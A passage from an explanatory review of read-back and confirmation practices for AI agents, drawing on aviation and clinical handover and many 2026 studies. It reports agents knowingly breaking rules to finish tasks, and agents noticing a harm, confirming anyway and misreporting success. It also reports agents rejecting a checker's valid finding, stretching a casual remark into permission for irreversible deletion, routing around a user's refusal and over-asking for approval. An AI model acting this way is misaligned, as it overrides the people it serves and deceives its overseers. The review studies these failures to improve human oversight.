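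A separate program can also enforce the rule from outside the model. In Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues' *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), such a program checks each action before it runs, blocks any that breaks the written rules, and tells the agent why so that it can correct the problem and try again. In tests with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the program blocked at least one action in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 shop trials. In the shop trials, 27 of the blocked actions lacked the customer's confirmation. That is at most one trial in fifty, consistent with the low rate for commercial models above.

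With blocking, agents completed 82% of tasks in the airline setting, up from 75%, and 87% in the shop, up from 86%, although Gemini did slightly worse with the airline. The program also enforced rules about refunds, baggage and cancellations, so the improvement does not show what confirmation alone contributes. When a program enforces confirmation, it doesn't depend on the agent remembering the rule, as it did for Lemkin and Yue, who had only an instruction in a conversation.

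Agents break rules for different reasons. *The Agent Knew* (2026) ran three open models on 20 τ²-bench airline tasks and found that they broke rules they had not checked, but rarely took an action after learning it was forbidden. Showing such an agent the rule at the right moment should help. In *Unfinished-Bench*, by contrast, agents had weighed the conflict between the rule and the task in writing before 75% of the violations in one set of runs. Most cited the user's goal as a reason. A reminder does little for an agent that already knows the rule and decides that finishing the task matters more.

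A rule can also lead agents to ask too many questions. In an experiment in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), the agents' standing instructions read only "Some actions need approval." Agents asked for unneeded approval in 278 runs. After the researchers changed the sentence to say that only the rules or the user's request could make approval necessary, the number fell to 112. ICAO avoids this problem by listing the items that a pilot must read back.

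### Approving commands and plans

Most commercial agents that pause for approval ask about one command or call at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems and reports that Claude Code asks before it runs a command on the Bash command line, and ChatGPT Actions asks before it calls an outside service. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user approve, edit or reject an action. Editing works like a controller's correction, because the user replaces the wrong value without explaining the whole request again. Devin, a coding agent, shows a plan for review and lets the user attach comments when approving it.

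Some systems decide when to ask for confirmation based on how much damage an action could do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run large computing jobs. The agents may read anything and work freely within the user's own project, but they must ask before riskier changes elsewhere. They always ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

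When an agent writes a program, a one-line description can miss the important actions inside the code. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) therefore scans the program for sensitive tools after the agent writes it, and pauses if it finds one. The user then approves the tools that the code will call.

Approving a plan gives a weaker guarantee, because the agent still has to write every command afterwards. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans for web browsing, software repair and household tasks in a simulated home, then carry them out. A plan counted as kept if the agent did every step in order, with extra actions allowed in between. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the models kept between 12% and 25% of their plans. On two other tests they kept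 between 22% and 45%, and on the web test WebArena between 42% and 68%. (The paper's summary gives 22–45% for the first three tests, which leaves out the 12% in its own results.)

Agents followed long plans least often. On Mind2Web, another web-browsing test, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps.

An agent that departs from its plan can still produce a good result. For example, it should change course if it finds the fault in a different file from the one it expected. The automatic matching of steps to actions may also have missed some steps that the agent did carry out. Still, a user who approves a ten-step plan and stops watching cannot assume the agent will carry out those ten steps.

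Oota and colleagues also wrote separate control programs that forced the agent to follow the type of plan it had chosen. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software problems. Some of these programs revised the plan partway through or tried several plans and kept the best, so following the plan accounts for only part of the gain.

### Does the command match the description?

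A pilot who reads back "heading 090" and then turns to 090 acts on the same intention both times and has years of practice in matching the turn to the words. The crew at Haneda also did what they intended, but their intention was wrong. A language model writes its description and its command as separate pieces of text. The software shows the description to the user and adds the user's "yes" to the conversation, and the model then reads the whole conversation and writes the command. The description influences the command, but nothing ensures that they agree. The agent in the shop could announce "no order since 2023" and then write a command with the cut-off at the end of that year.

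How often an agent's stated decision differs from its action depends partly on how researchers measure it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played poker, where each decision is a simple choice such as fold, call or raise. The models explained their thinking, stated a decision and then made a move. When a program guessed the stated decision from phrases in the explanation, it found a mismatch in 26% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of these were errors by the program. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" has mentioned two moves, and the program often picked the wrong one. When the models put their decision on a separate labelled line, the mismatch rate fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. For a third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, the rate was 1.4%, though it wrote that line in only 62% of its answers.

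This is good evidence that a model usually does what it has just said it would do. Approvals are a harder case, because the user's reply, and sometimes hours of other work, can come between the description and the command. Even a 1% mismatch rate would matter to someone whose agent takes a hundred actions a day.

Wang found more mismatches one step earlier, between the rule and the decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to state its chance of winning, the cost of staying in, the rule for comparing them, and its decision. Of 1,928 decisions, 218 (11%) broke the rule the model had just stated. In one hand the rule required a raise, but the model called because it judged the hand "marginal". Nearly all of these errors were too cautious, and telling the model to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved them.

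This is a reason for an agent's read-back to show the decision as well as the rule. The agent may apply a rule such as "old means no order since 2023" wrongly when it chooses the rows. An action preview gives the date condition and row count after the agent has chosen the rows, so the owner can see an error in applying the rule.

An agent's stated worry predicts its actions much less reliably than its stated decision does. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where they read a fact about a person that made the final action harmful. Agents that did not write out their reasoning almost never mentioned the fact before confirming the action. When agents did write it out, they often described the conflict, confirmed anyway and reported success without telling the user about it. Asking them first whether anything should stop the action reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 percentage points without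 written reasoning and 12 with it. A user who sees only the final request for approval would not learn that the agent had noticed a problem, so a read-back should include any doubt the agent has written down.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that an agent repeating a task will tend to use the same tools in the same order but vary the values it gives them, on the idea that training teaches the choice of tool more firmly than the choice of value. If this is right, an agent that writes its command again after approval will probably still delete from the customers table but may use a different date from the one it read back.

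### Running only what the user approved

The remedy is for the agent to write the exact command once, before asking for approval. The software stores that command, shows it to the user, and runs the stored copy after the user says yes, without going back to the model. If anything in the command changes, the user has to approve it again.

Under European payment rules, when someone confirms a remote payment, the code they enter must be tied to the amount and payee they see, and changing either makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its system also requires a program to build the approval message from the stored command, and shows the agent's own explanation separately, marked as untrusted. Otherwise, the command that runs could match the one approved but not the description the user saw.

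Existing products often don't ensure that the command a user approves is the one the agent runs. Kodathala and colleagues could test this in eight of the programs that run agents, and in four of them something could change the command between approval and execution.

They also tested how much the source of the description matters. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to another address. Fifteen language models, acting as approvers, first saw the agent's description, which did not mention the copy, and all approved. Then they saw a message built from the command, which listed both recipients, and all refused. Across all the tests, building the message from the command raised the share of bad actions the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled bad ones, mostly because of a flaw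 in the test material. No people took part, so these figures do not show whether users would notice as much.

Kodathala and colleagues had users approve on a separate phone, but in their experiments this had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy message on the same computer.

A stored command can delete different records from the ones the owner approved. Suppose she approves the deletion of 38,450 customer records, the agent's software runs the command an hour later, and one of those customers has placed an order in the meantime. If the command contains the condition "last order before 1 January 2023, or no order at all", the database checks it again and keeps that customer's record, but it also deletes anyone who registered during that hour and hasn't ordered, though the count she saw didn't include them. If the command contains a fixed list of 38,450 customer numbers, it deletes exactly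 the records she approved, including the one with the new order.

A careful system would delete only records that are on the approved list and still meet the condition. It could also stop and ask again if the number of matching records has changed. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a database that checks, at the moment of writing, whether the records behind an agent's decision have changed since the agent read them. In a test that staged such changes, a database without this check accepted the outdated write in 48.3% of runs. In ordinary use, how often records change between the read and the write will depend on how busy the database is and how long people take to approve.

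### Where to put the check

Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where an interpretation starts to govern what the system does. The agent in the shop first crosses it when it writes "no order since 2023" into its plan, because every later step will rely on that definition. The agent crosses it again when it sends the deletion to the database.

One confirmation, such as approval of the plan, is therefore not enough for a task like this. The owner can correct an assumption most easily before the agent plans around it, when that takes only a sentence. She also needs to see the action preview just before the command runs, because by then the agent may have departed from its plan or the records may have changed.

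Speech leaves less time for a read-back. Xu and colleagues distinguish the moment when a speaker seems to have finished from the moment when the system commits to an interpretation. Before it commits, even while the speaker is still talking, a system can prepare an action as long as it can still discard it. One system they describe predicts the end of a sentence up to 2.56 seconds in advance, which cuts its average response delay by about half a second. Preparing early is harmless when the system is looking up a price. But if the owner says "delete the old records, no, wait, archive them", the system must discard the deletion it prepared.

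When a user interrupts a voice agent, it may stop speaking without cancelling the action, a distinction Xu and colleagues point out. Similarly, Yue's typed orders to stop appeared in the conversation while her agent kept issuing commands.

Once a command has run, a correction comes too late, and the user needs a way to reverse the command. Xu and colleagues mention a robot that plans its movements well ahead but releases only a short stretch at a time, so it can still cancel the rest. The agent in the shop could work the same way, deleting a hundred records and then pausing so the owner can check which customers it removed before it continues.

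## Do people notice errors in what an agent reads back?

People often approve an agent's mistakes even when the evidence is on the screen. In recent experiments, they missed between a third and almost nine-tenths of the errors that came without a warning. They caught errors most often when something was visibly missing or broken, and least often when the error followed dozens of harmless requests.

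### What a controller knows and a user doesn't

If a controller tells a crew to descend to 12,000 feet and the crew reads back "two thousand", the controller only has to compare that with a number chosen seconds earlier. Controllers are also trained to listen for a few standard items, such as altitude. Even so, they missed between a tenth and half of the errors on the American tapes.

The owner of the online shop has less to check the agent's command against, because she wrote "old customer records" without giving a date, table or condition. She has to work out what the command does, which takes some knowledge of databases, and then decide whether she wants that. She may not have thought about customers who registered last week until she read the command.

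Users may also disagree about what the right answer is. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had estimated the child's ticket price because it could not find it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who spotted this wanted different calculations, such as using the average, highest or weekend price.

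Many confirmations show only the command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, technical users can often judge a command, but other users typically cannot. The most informative displays, such as a plan or a list of changed lines, appear with the kinds of request that users see least often.

Even a programmer couldn't judge some commands from the approval prompt alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents that harmed users' files. One prompt showed "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. Because the reports cover only cases that caused harm, they can't show how often people approve a command they don't understand and no harm follows.

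### A chat record or a diagram

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better view of an agent's work helps people find its mistakes. They gave 20 regular users of AI agents a description of an office task and the prompt sent to the agent, then replayed the agent's work. Participants judged whether the agent had succeeded. In some sessions they saw only the chat, which included a list of steps and the result. In others they could also open a diagram of the steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

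Participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) with the chat alone and in 15 of 23 (65%) with the diagram. How much the diagram helped depended heavily on the kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Chat only | Chat and diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
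| The prompt left out a separate list for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added every customer review to a spreadsheet, including those already there | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when the mistake changed the path of the data. In the book task, one participant saw two branches where there should have been three. But the diagram of the CV task looked the same whether or not the agent had judged the location correctly, so a participant had to doubt one fact in a CV to catch that mistake.

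Participants who looked only at the finished output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions. One saw three entries for three CVs in the final spreadsheet and assumed that the agent had done its job. The participant compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry. Participants who compared sources, such as the prompt and the spreadsheet, judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who compared sources and those who didn't.

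Every task contained a mistake, so a participant who distrusted everything would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show how often the diagram would lead people to reject good work. In the two tasks with a faulty prompt, participants also had an advantage over ordinary users, because they could compare the prompt with a description of what it should have asked for.

### Confident and wrong

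People can miss errors even when they have a written specification and the skills to check the work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Each task came with written requirements and automatic tests, and the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct, two had a fault that made the tests fail, and two passed the tests but had a silent fault.

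Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so a lack of checking does not explain most of the misses. But in 23 cases that checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should clearly be zero. To expose the fault by testing, a participant had to think of a case like this and know the right answer in advance, as a controller does when listening to a read-back. In five cases, people ran a test that exposed the fault but did not recognise what the result meant.

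Participants' confidence did not show whether they had fixed a fault. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent faults they failed to fix, and their average ratings were nearly as high for failures as for successes. A nurse who mishears a dose can be just as confident. Asking "are you sure?" before an action will therefore stop few of these mistakes.

The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent faults and the six beginners resolved 17%, though these groups were small. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

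Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues hoped that better summaries would help people find errors in an agent's answers. In their second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three summary formats. They recognised 39% of wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% from a short text with links to evidence, and 65% from a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. However, the questions differed between formats, and the best and worst formats were only six answers apart.

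For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into a full interface and tested it against the original record of steps with 12 new people. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. Their published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants rejected with the old interface.

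With the new interface, people who found an error took about 230 seconds to do so instead of 271. But the interface also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. One likely reason is that the list relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported it had met. A read-back based on the agent's own account can make a mistake look as though someone has already checked it.

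### Checking while the agent works

The studies above tested whether people notice errors in finished work, when it may be too late to prevent harm. Zhou and colleagues found that people finished faster when the agent also paused for confirmation along the way, but they did not measure what share of errors people caught.

Nearly all of the time saved came from early errors, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. They saved about 2% for errors in the middle of a task and added 4.5% for late errors. Each check was also 38% shorter, because participants had only the latest steps to review. That could make errors easier to notice, but six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so they had good reason to be alert. Someone whose agent is usually right would probably look less closely.

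In their earlier trial with real agents, eight people worked through 40 tasks and failed to identify an existing error in five. In three of those five, they could see something had gone wrong but could not find where. The most common fault was a mismatch between what an agent listed and what it did. One agent listed "click July 4th" but the screenshot showed July 9th selected, so a user who checked only the list would have approved the wrong date.

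People who can see both an agent's plan and its actions may not compare them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, for example by hiding terms. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so fast. They also paid less attention to parts of the page that the agent was not using.

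In 14 of the 16 tasks, people were still less likely to fall for a dark pattern when supervising an agent. They were cautious, and often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll down and read the whole page. This supports human checking, but checking works only when the user has some expectation of what the agent should do.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

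A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading. Controllers also accept more than 99% of read-backs, and nearly all of those are correct. If 97% of an agent's requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one just to change direction, so the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes in plans they catch.

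Users' settings are clearer evidence of their impatience with prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Of the 290 reports of harmed files, 80 involved actions that users had approved in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes these advance approvals to the hundreds of prompts that users would otherwise have to answer in a session.

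Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Researchers can measure this only by adding requests that people ought to refuse. Anthropic did so with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run.

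Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue. But unless the software chose at random when to show the dangerous command, the fall may partly reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The low starting rate is more troubling, because even testers who had seen few requests approved five in six dangerous commands.

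The 13.6% may be too high or too low. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so people at work would probably be more careful. But the command was clearly dangerous, and a real one may look harmless. Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings and a language model graded the harm, so this comparison is only suggestive.

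Approval by habit also affects software that learns from past decisions. If a user has approved the same kind of command 40 times, the software may stop asking for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. In those cases, the software would wrongly treat the approvals as considered decisions.

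Refusing can also feel pointless. One practitioner in the study turned down several requests, and the agent continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

People might read an agent's requests more carefully if it asks less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's claim that a sandbox, which confines an agent to a restricted area of the computer and lets it act freely there, cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. This figure does not measure whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

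### Conditions that helped

People had little trouble noticing conspicuous errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified the faults that made the tests fail, because a comment beside the failed tests pointed to the problem. Similarly, in the book task, where the diagram was missing a branch, all five people who had the diagram judged the task correctly, although so did four of the six who had only the chat.

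A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks differed, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, one success undoes most of the effect of a failure, and an agent that is usually right will almost always follow an error with a success.

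Learning about their own mistakes seems to have helped people more. After the first three tasks, participants saw the results of their solutions. They fixed 28% of the silent faults before this feedback and 51% after it. They checked no more often in the second round, and their confidence barely changed, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Most users get no such feedback, and may learn that they approved a mistake only when its effects appear. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as more noticeable than did those who considered it plausible but had not experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for, or the people who report experience may be the ones who notice such failures, since someone who overlooked a failure would not report having experienced it. To find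 the failures they overlooked, users have to rely on the agent's report, which may be wrong, or search the record of its actions themselves.

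## Which parts of read-back carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

The agent's half of a read-back carries over well. Software can make an agent repeat a number digit by digit, show the exact action it is about to take, and run only the command the user approved, which is a stricter check than any rule can impose on a pilot. The user's half, the hear-back, carries over badly because most users have no training in it and often don't know what a correct reply would look like.

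Read-back works on the radio because of six conditions, which hold only in part between a user and an agent.

| Condition | Controller and pilot | User and agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small, fixed vocabulary | Yes, by international rule | Not for requests, but yes for the agent's actions |
| Training on both sides | Yes | Only for the agent |
| A sender who knows the right answer | Yes, having just chosen it | For the goal, often not for the command |
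| Few items at a time | Usually | Only if designers limit them |
| A receiver whose words and acts agree | Usually | Not reliably, but software can guarantee it for a single command |
| A low cost per check | A few seconds | Low for one check, high for hundreds |

### What holds and what doesn't

Nobody can make users keep to a small vocabulary. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, gives the example "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. An agent's actions are much easier to limit. An email program has one command for archiving and another for deleting, so the agent can read a vague request back in precise terms.

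Fixed formats also make a value easier to capture. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI by having them ask a simulated caller for values missing from a record. An agent passed a task only if it stored the exact value in an ordinary version of the call, one with heavy noise, and one with interruptions. Agents passed 60% of the tasks with dates and 47% with phone numbers, but only 2% with drug names. Drug names also come from a fixed list, but the agents didn't have it.

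A few sentences of instruction can train an agent to use read-back. When agents decided for themselves when to check a value, they passed 14% to 41% of tasks, depending on the system. When their instructions prescribed spelling, read-back, correction and confirmation, they passed 37% to 54%, and each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer. More reasoning did not substitute for the prescribed steps. It raised the OpenAI model's score from 15% to 20% without them and lowered it from 46% to 39% with them.

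The caller in Ray and Barres's study was a program that spelled accurately and corrected every faulty read-back. Real users are less dependable, and they may also say less to a machine than to a colleague. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI member talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams. As the task got harder, the human teams talked slightly more and the mixed teams talked less. Practice might help, since programmers who saw the results of their earlier checks went on to fix 51% of silent faults, up from 28%.

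Users know better than anyone else what they want. The owner of the online shop knows why she wants the old customer records gone, but she may not be able to read the command that deletes them. A read-back should therefore describe the command's effects in her terms, such as which customers' records she will lose. This has limits, because three people who found the same flaw in an agent's aquarium prices each wanted a different calculation.

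The number of items matters for agents much as it does for pilots, who make errors reading back about 4% of en route clearances with five or more pieces of information. When Ray and Barres asked their agents to collect three values in one call, only 53% of calls ended with all three correct, although the agents got 75% of the individual values right. Checking each value before asking for the next, and letting the agent try again, raised success on calls with two or three values from 64% to 82%. But splitting a long request means more interruptions.

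Agreement between words and actions is the condition that software can improve most. Language models playing poker contradicted their stated decision in under 2% of cases, but models repairing software followed only 12% to 25% of their stated plans. If the software stores the approved command and runs that copy, the command it runs cannot differ from the one approved. The Coast Guard pilots at Haneda had no such mechanism. They read back "holding point C5" and then crossed it.

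The burden of confirmation depends mostly on how often the agent asks. Read-back on a ward round took 34 seconds per patient, which is reasonable for a dozen orders. A coding agent may ask hundreds of times in a session, and testers who had already answered 50 requests refused a clearly dangerous command only about 5% of the time. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes one way to ask less often. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The software asks the user before uploading a file (always) and scrolls a page without asking (never). For a button click (maybe), a language model decides whether the user needs to approve it.

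### A simple model

A short formula shows how these conditions combine:

Errors that get through = m × (1 − s × c)

Here m is the share of requests the agent misunderstands, s is the share of those misunderstandings that the read-back makes visible, and c is the chance that the user catches a visible one. The values of m and s below are invented for illustration. Suppose the agent misunderstands 2% of requests and the user catches 63% of visible errors, as American tower controllers did, which is a generous assumption for someone without training.

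If the agent only repeats the user's words, perhaps 30% of misunderstandings become visible, and the rate of uncaught errors is 2% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.63), or 1.6%. If it shows the exact action, perhaps 90% become visible, and the rate is 2% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.63), or 0.9%. In 10,000 requests, 162 errors would go uncaught in the first case and 87 in the second.

Because s and c multiply, even a display that reveals every error helps little if the user doesn't read it. If users caught only 14% of visible errors, matching the share of testers who refused the dangerous command, showing the exact action would leave an error rate of 1.7%, which is worse than repeating the words to an attentive listener. An exact command is also harder to read than a repeated sentence, so raising s may lower c. In this example, c could fall from 0.63 to 0.21 before the preview lost its advantage.

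The formula assumes that a caught error gets fixed, which is nearly always true on the radio. Voice agents fix far fewer of the errors they catch. Among the wrong values that the agents in *τ-Elicitation* checked, only 24% to 37% ended up correct, even with a caller who always gave the right correction. The agents often insisted on the wrong value or invented a new one. If 35% of caught errors are repaired, a fair guess for speech, confirming the exact action lets 1.6% through, which is no better than repeating the words would be if every caught error were repaired. Typed corrections should work better, since an agent given the same 200 tasks as text passed them all.

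The formula also leaves out errors that begin after the check, such as a command that fails halfway. And m may change, because a user who relies on the preview may write requests less carefully.

### Judging the practices

ICAO reserves "take-off" for a single clearance. An agent could similarly reserve a word, such as "delete", that the user must type before it does anything irreversible, while "looks good" or "go ahead" would approve only the plan. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete one file from a development machine and, when it asked for confirmation, answered, "You don't need to run it by me, just do it." The agent saved a note that the user preferred action over confirmation "even for irreversible actions". If the agent had required a reserved word, a casual remark about one file could not have become permission to delete others.

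The software has to enforce the typed confirmation word, because rules weaken as agents reword them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tracked a fixed instruction to stop as one agent handed work to the next. By a second model's assessment, information was lost in 28% of 120 handovers in which a deadline came before the instruction, and in none where the instruction was passed on unchanged. Typing a word takes little effort and is worth requiring for a few actions, but a user who has to type "delete" fifty times a day will do it as automatically as clicking "OK".

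Spelling out digits and names has the best evidence, but mostly for speech. OpenAI's guide to voice prompting recommends that agents read numbers back digit by digit, because reading them as whole numbers can hide errors. If the user corrects one digit, the agent should repeat the entire number. In Ray and Barres's calls, the agents corrected 10% of wrong values without any check, 26% after a read-back, 24% after asking for the spelling and 35% after both. The agents chose when to check, so these differences may partly reflect which errors they checked.

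The simulated callers in *EVA-Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, spell with the NATO alphabet ("C as in Charlie") only after the agent has misheard them, which saves time on easy calls. Spelling adds almost nothing in text, where an agent can better guard against a mistyped account number by showing the name on the account.

Stating assumptions is the practice most worth borrowing, though it comes more from medicine, where a doctor sums up a handover in her own words, than from aviation. If an agent repeats "old customer records", the shop's owner can't tell how it interpreted "old", but the owner can correct "no order since 2023". However, an agent can list only the assumptions it recognises, and models are poor at recognising when a request needs clarification. It is therefore safer to take the assumptions from the finished command, which has to include the date. They also need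 to be brief. In *PARLEY* (2026), which set pairs of agents cooperative puzzles, 17% of the failures came from messages that were ambiguous, wordy or redundant.

An agent can ask "Which records do you mean?" instead of "Shall I proceed?" A user can answer "Shall I proceed?" without reading anything, as KLM's captain answered "Is he not clear, then?" with an emphatic yes. The open question makes her say what she wants before the agent's guess can influence her, which gives her something like the controller's advantage of having chosen the answer beforehand. *AgentAbstain* accepts either an open question or a list of interpretations as a proper response to an ambiguous request, but not a silent choice. A list is quicker to answer but may omit the right answer. The case for open questions rests on this reasoning, not on an experiment comparing the two, and they are too slow to use for every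 small step.

Naming the target precisely takes little effort, and there is good evidence that it matters for AI agents too. At Tenerife, Pan Am's crew were told to take "the third one" and were unsure where to start counting, whereas "Charlie 3" would have identified the taxiway. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) found a similar problem in 640 code edits. When edits named their target by line number and the file had shifted by one line, they corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed without changing the file when that text was missing.

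A target should be something the agent can recognise when it gets there. Under OpenAI's guide, a payment confirmation should state the amount, the target and the consequence, as in charging "the card on file $248.16 for the remaining balance", so that the user can check each part.

Agents can extend the nurse's call of "given" by reporting completion with proof. Under OpenAI's guide, an agent may claim to have done something only after the tool has succeeded, which would have prevented some false reports. Xu and colleagues go further with "agency closure", in which the system also observes the result, compares it with what the user intended, repairs any mismatch and tells the user.

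The agent shouldn't judge its own proof. In one *PARLEY* puzzle, the checking tool reported one remaining difference between two grids, but both agents said the grids "perfectly match" and blamed the tool. The software, rather than the agent, can attach the evidence, for example "41,200 customers before, 2,750 after". *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, drawing on clinical handover methods such as I-PASS. Its system compares a worker's written report with the computer's records, tracks where each fact came from and marks conflicts. The system's reports contained substantially less misinformation than a language model's summary of the same material, but the test covered only 13 situations, and nobody observed a person taking over the work. Proof after the fact can't prevent an error, but it takes little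 effort, and agents need it more than nurses do.

A separate program can do much of the checking that people do badly. Althoubi ran a simple program over 9,930 commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Checking only the syntax and whether the named program exists caught half of the errors with no false alarms. But a command can be valid and still do something the user didn't want, such as deleting every customer.

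*Think Before You Act* (2026) adds a check against written rules. A language model turns the rules into yes-or-no questions in advance. Before certain actions run, the system discards any action that fails this check and tells the agent why. Models can also check for omissions. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), trained models caught about three-quarters of the handover notes labelled as missing safety information, though the notes were artificial.

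An automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that human testers mostly approved, so it protects against obvious danger better than human approval does. It can't determine what the owner meant by "old", so the agent still has to ask her.

### Proposals to treat agents as crew

Several writers have suggested adopting aviation's rules wholesale. Caimito's *Crew Resource Management for AI Pairing* (2026) recommends standard callouts when programmers work with agents on risky jobs such as moving data. It argues that fast output leaves people less time to notice that the work has drifted, and that callouts restore some of that time. The argument is sensible, but it is based on practice rather than a trial. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of systems in which agents talk to each other, calls for similar confirmations before high-impact actions.

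Aviation researchers have worked on the vocabulary that AI systems use with pilots. *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) proposed that pilots and AI systems speak a controlled language that puts clarity ahead of naturalness. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) instructed models playing the controller to use ICAO phrases and read headings digit by digit, then scored them against a transcript of a real flight. The scores show whether a model sounds like a controller, but not whether it notices a wrong read-back.

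*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) came closer to covering the hear-back, because it judged AI controllers by the competencies expected of human ones. These include verifying and correcting read-backs, but the test left that competency out. The AI controllers sent text with a fixed set of actions and a fixed syntax, which removes most chances to mishear.

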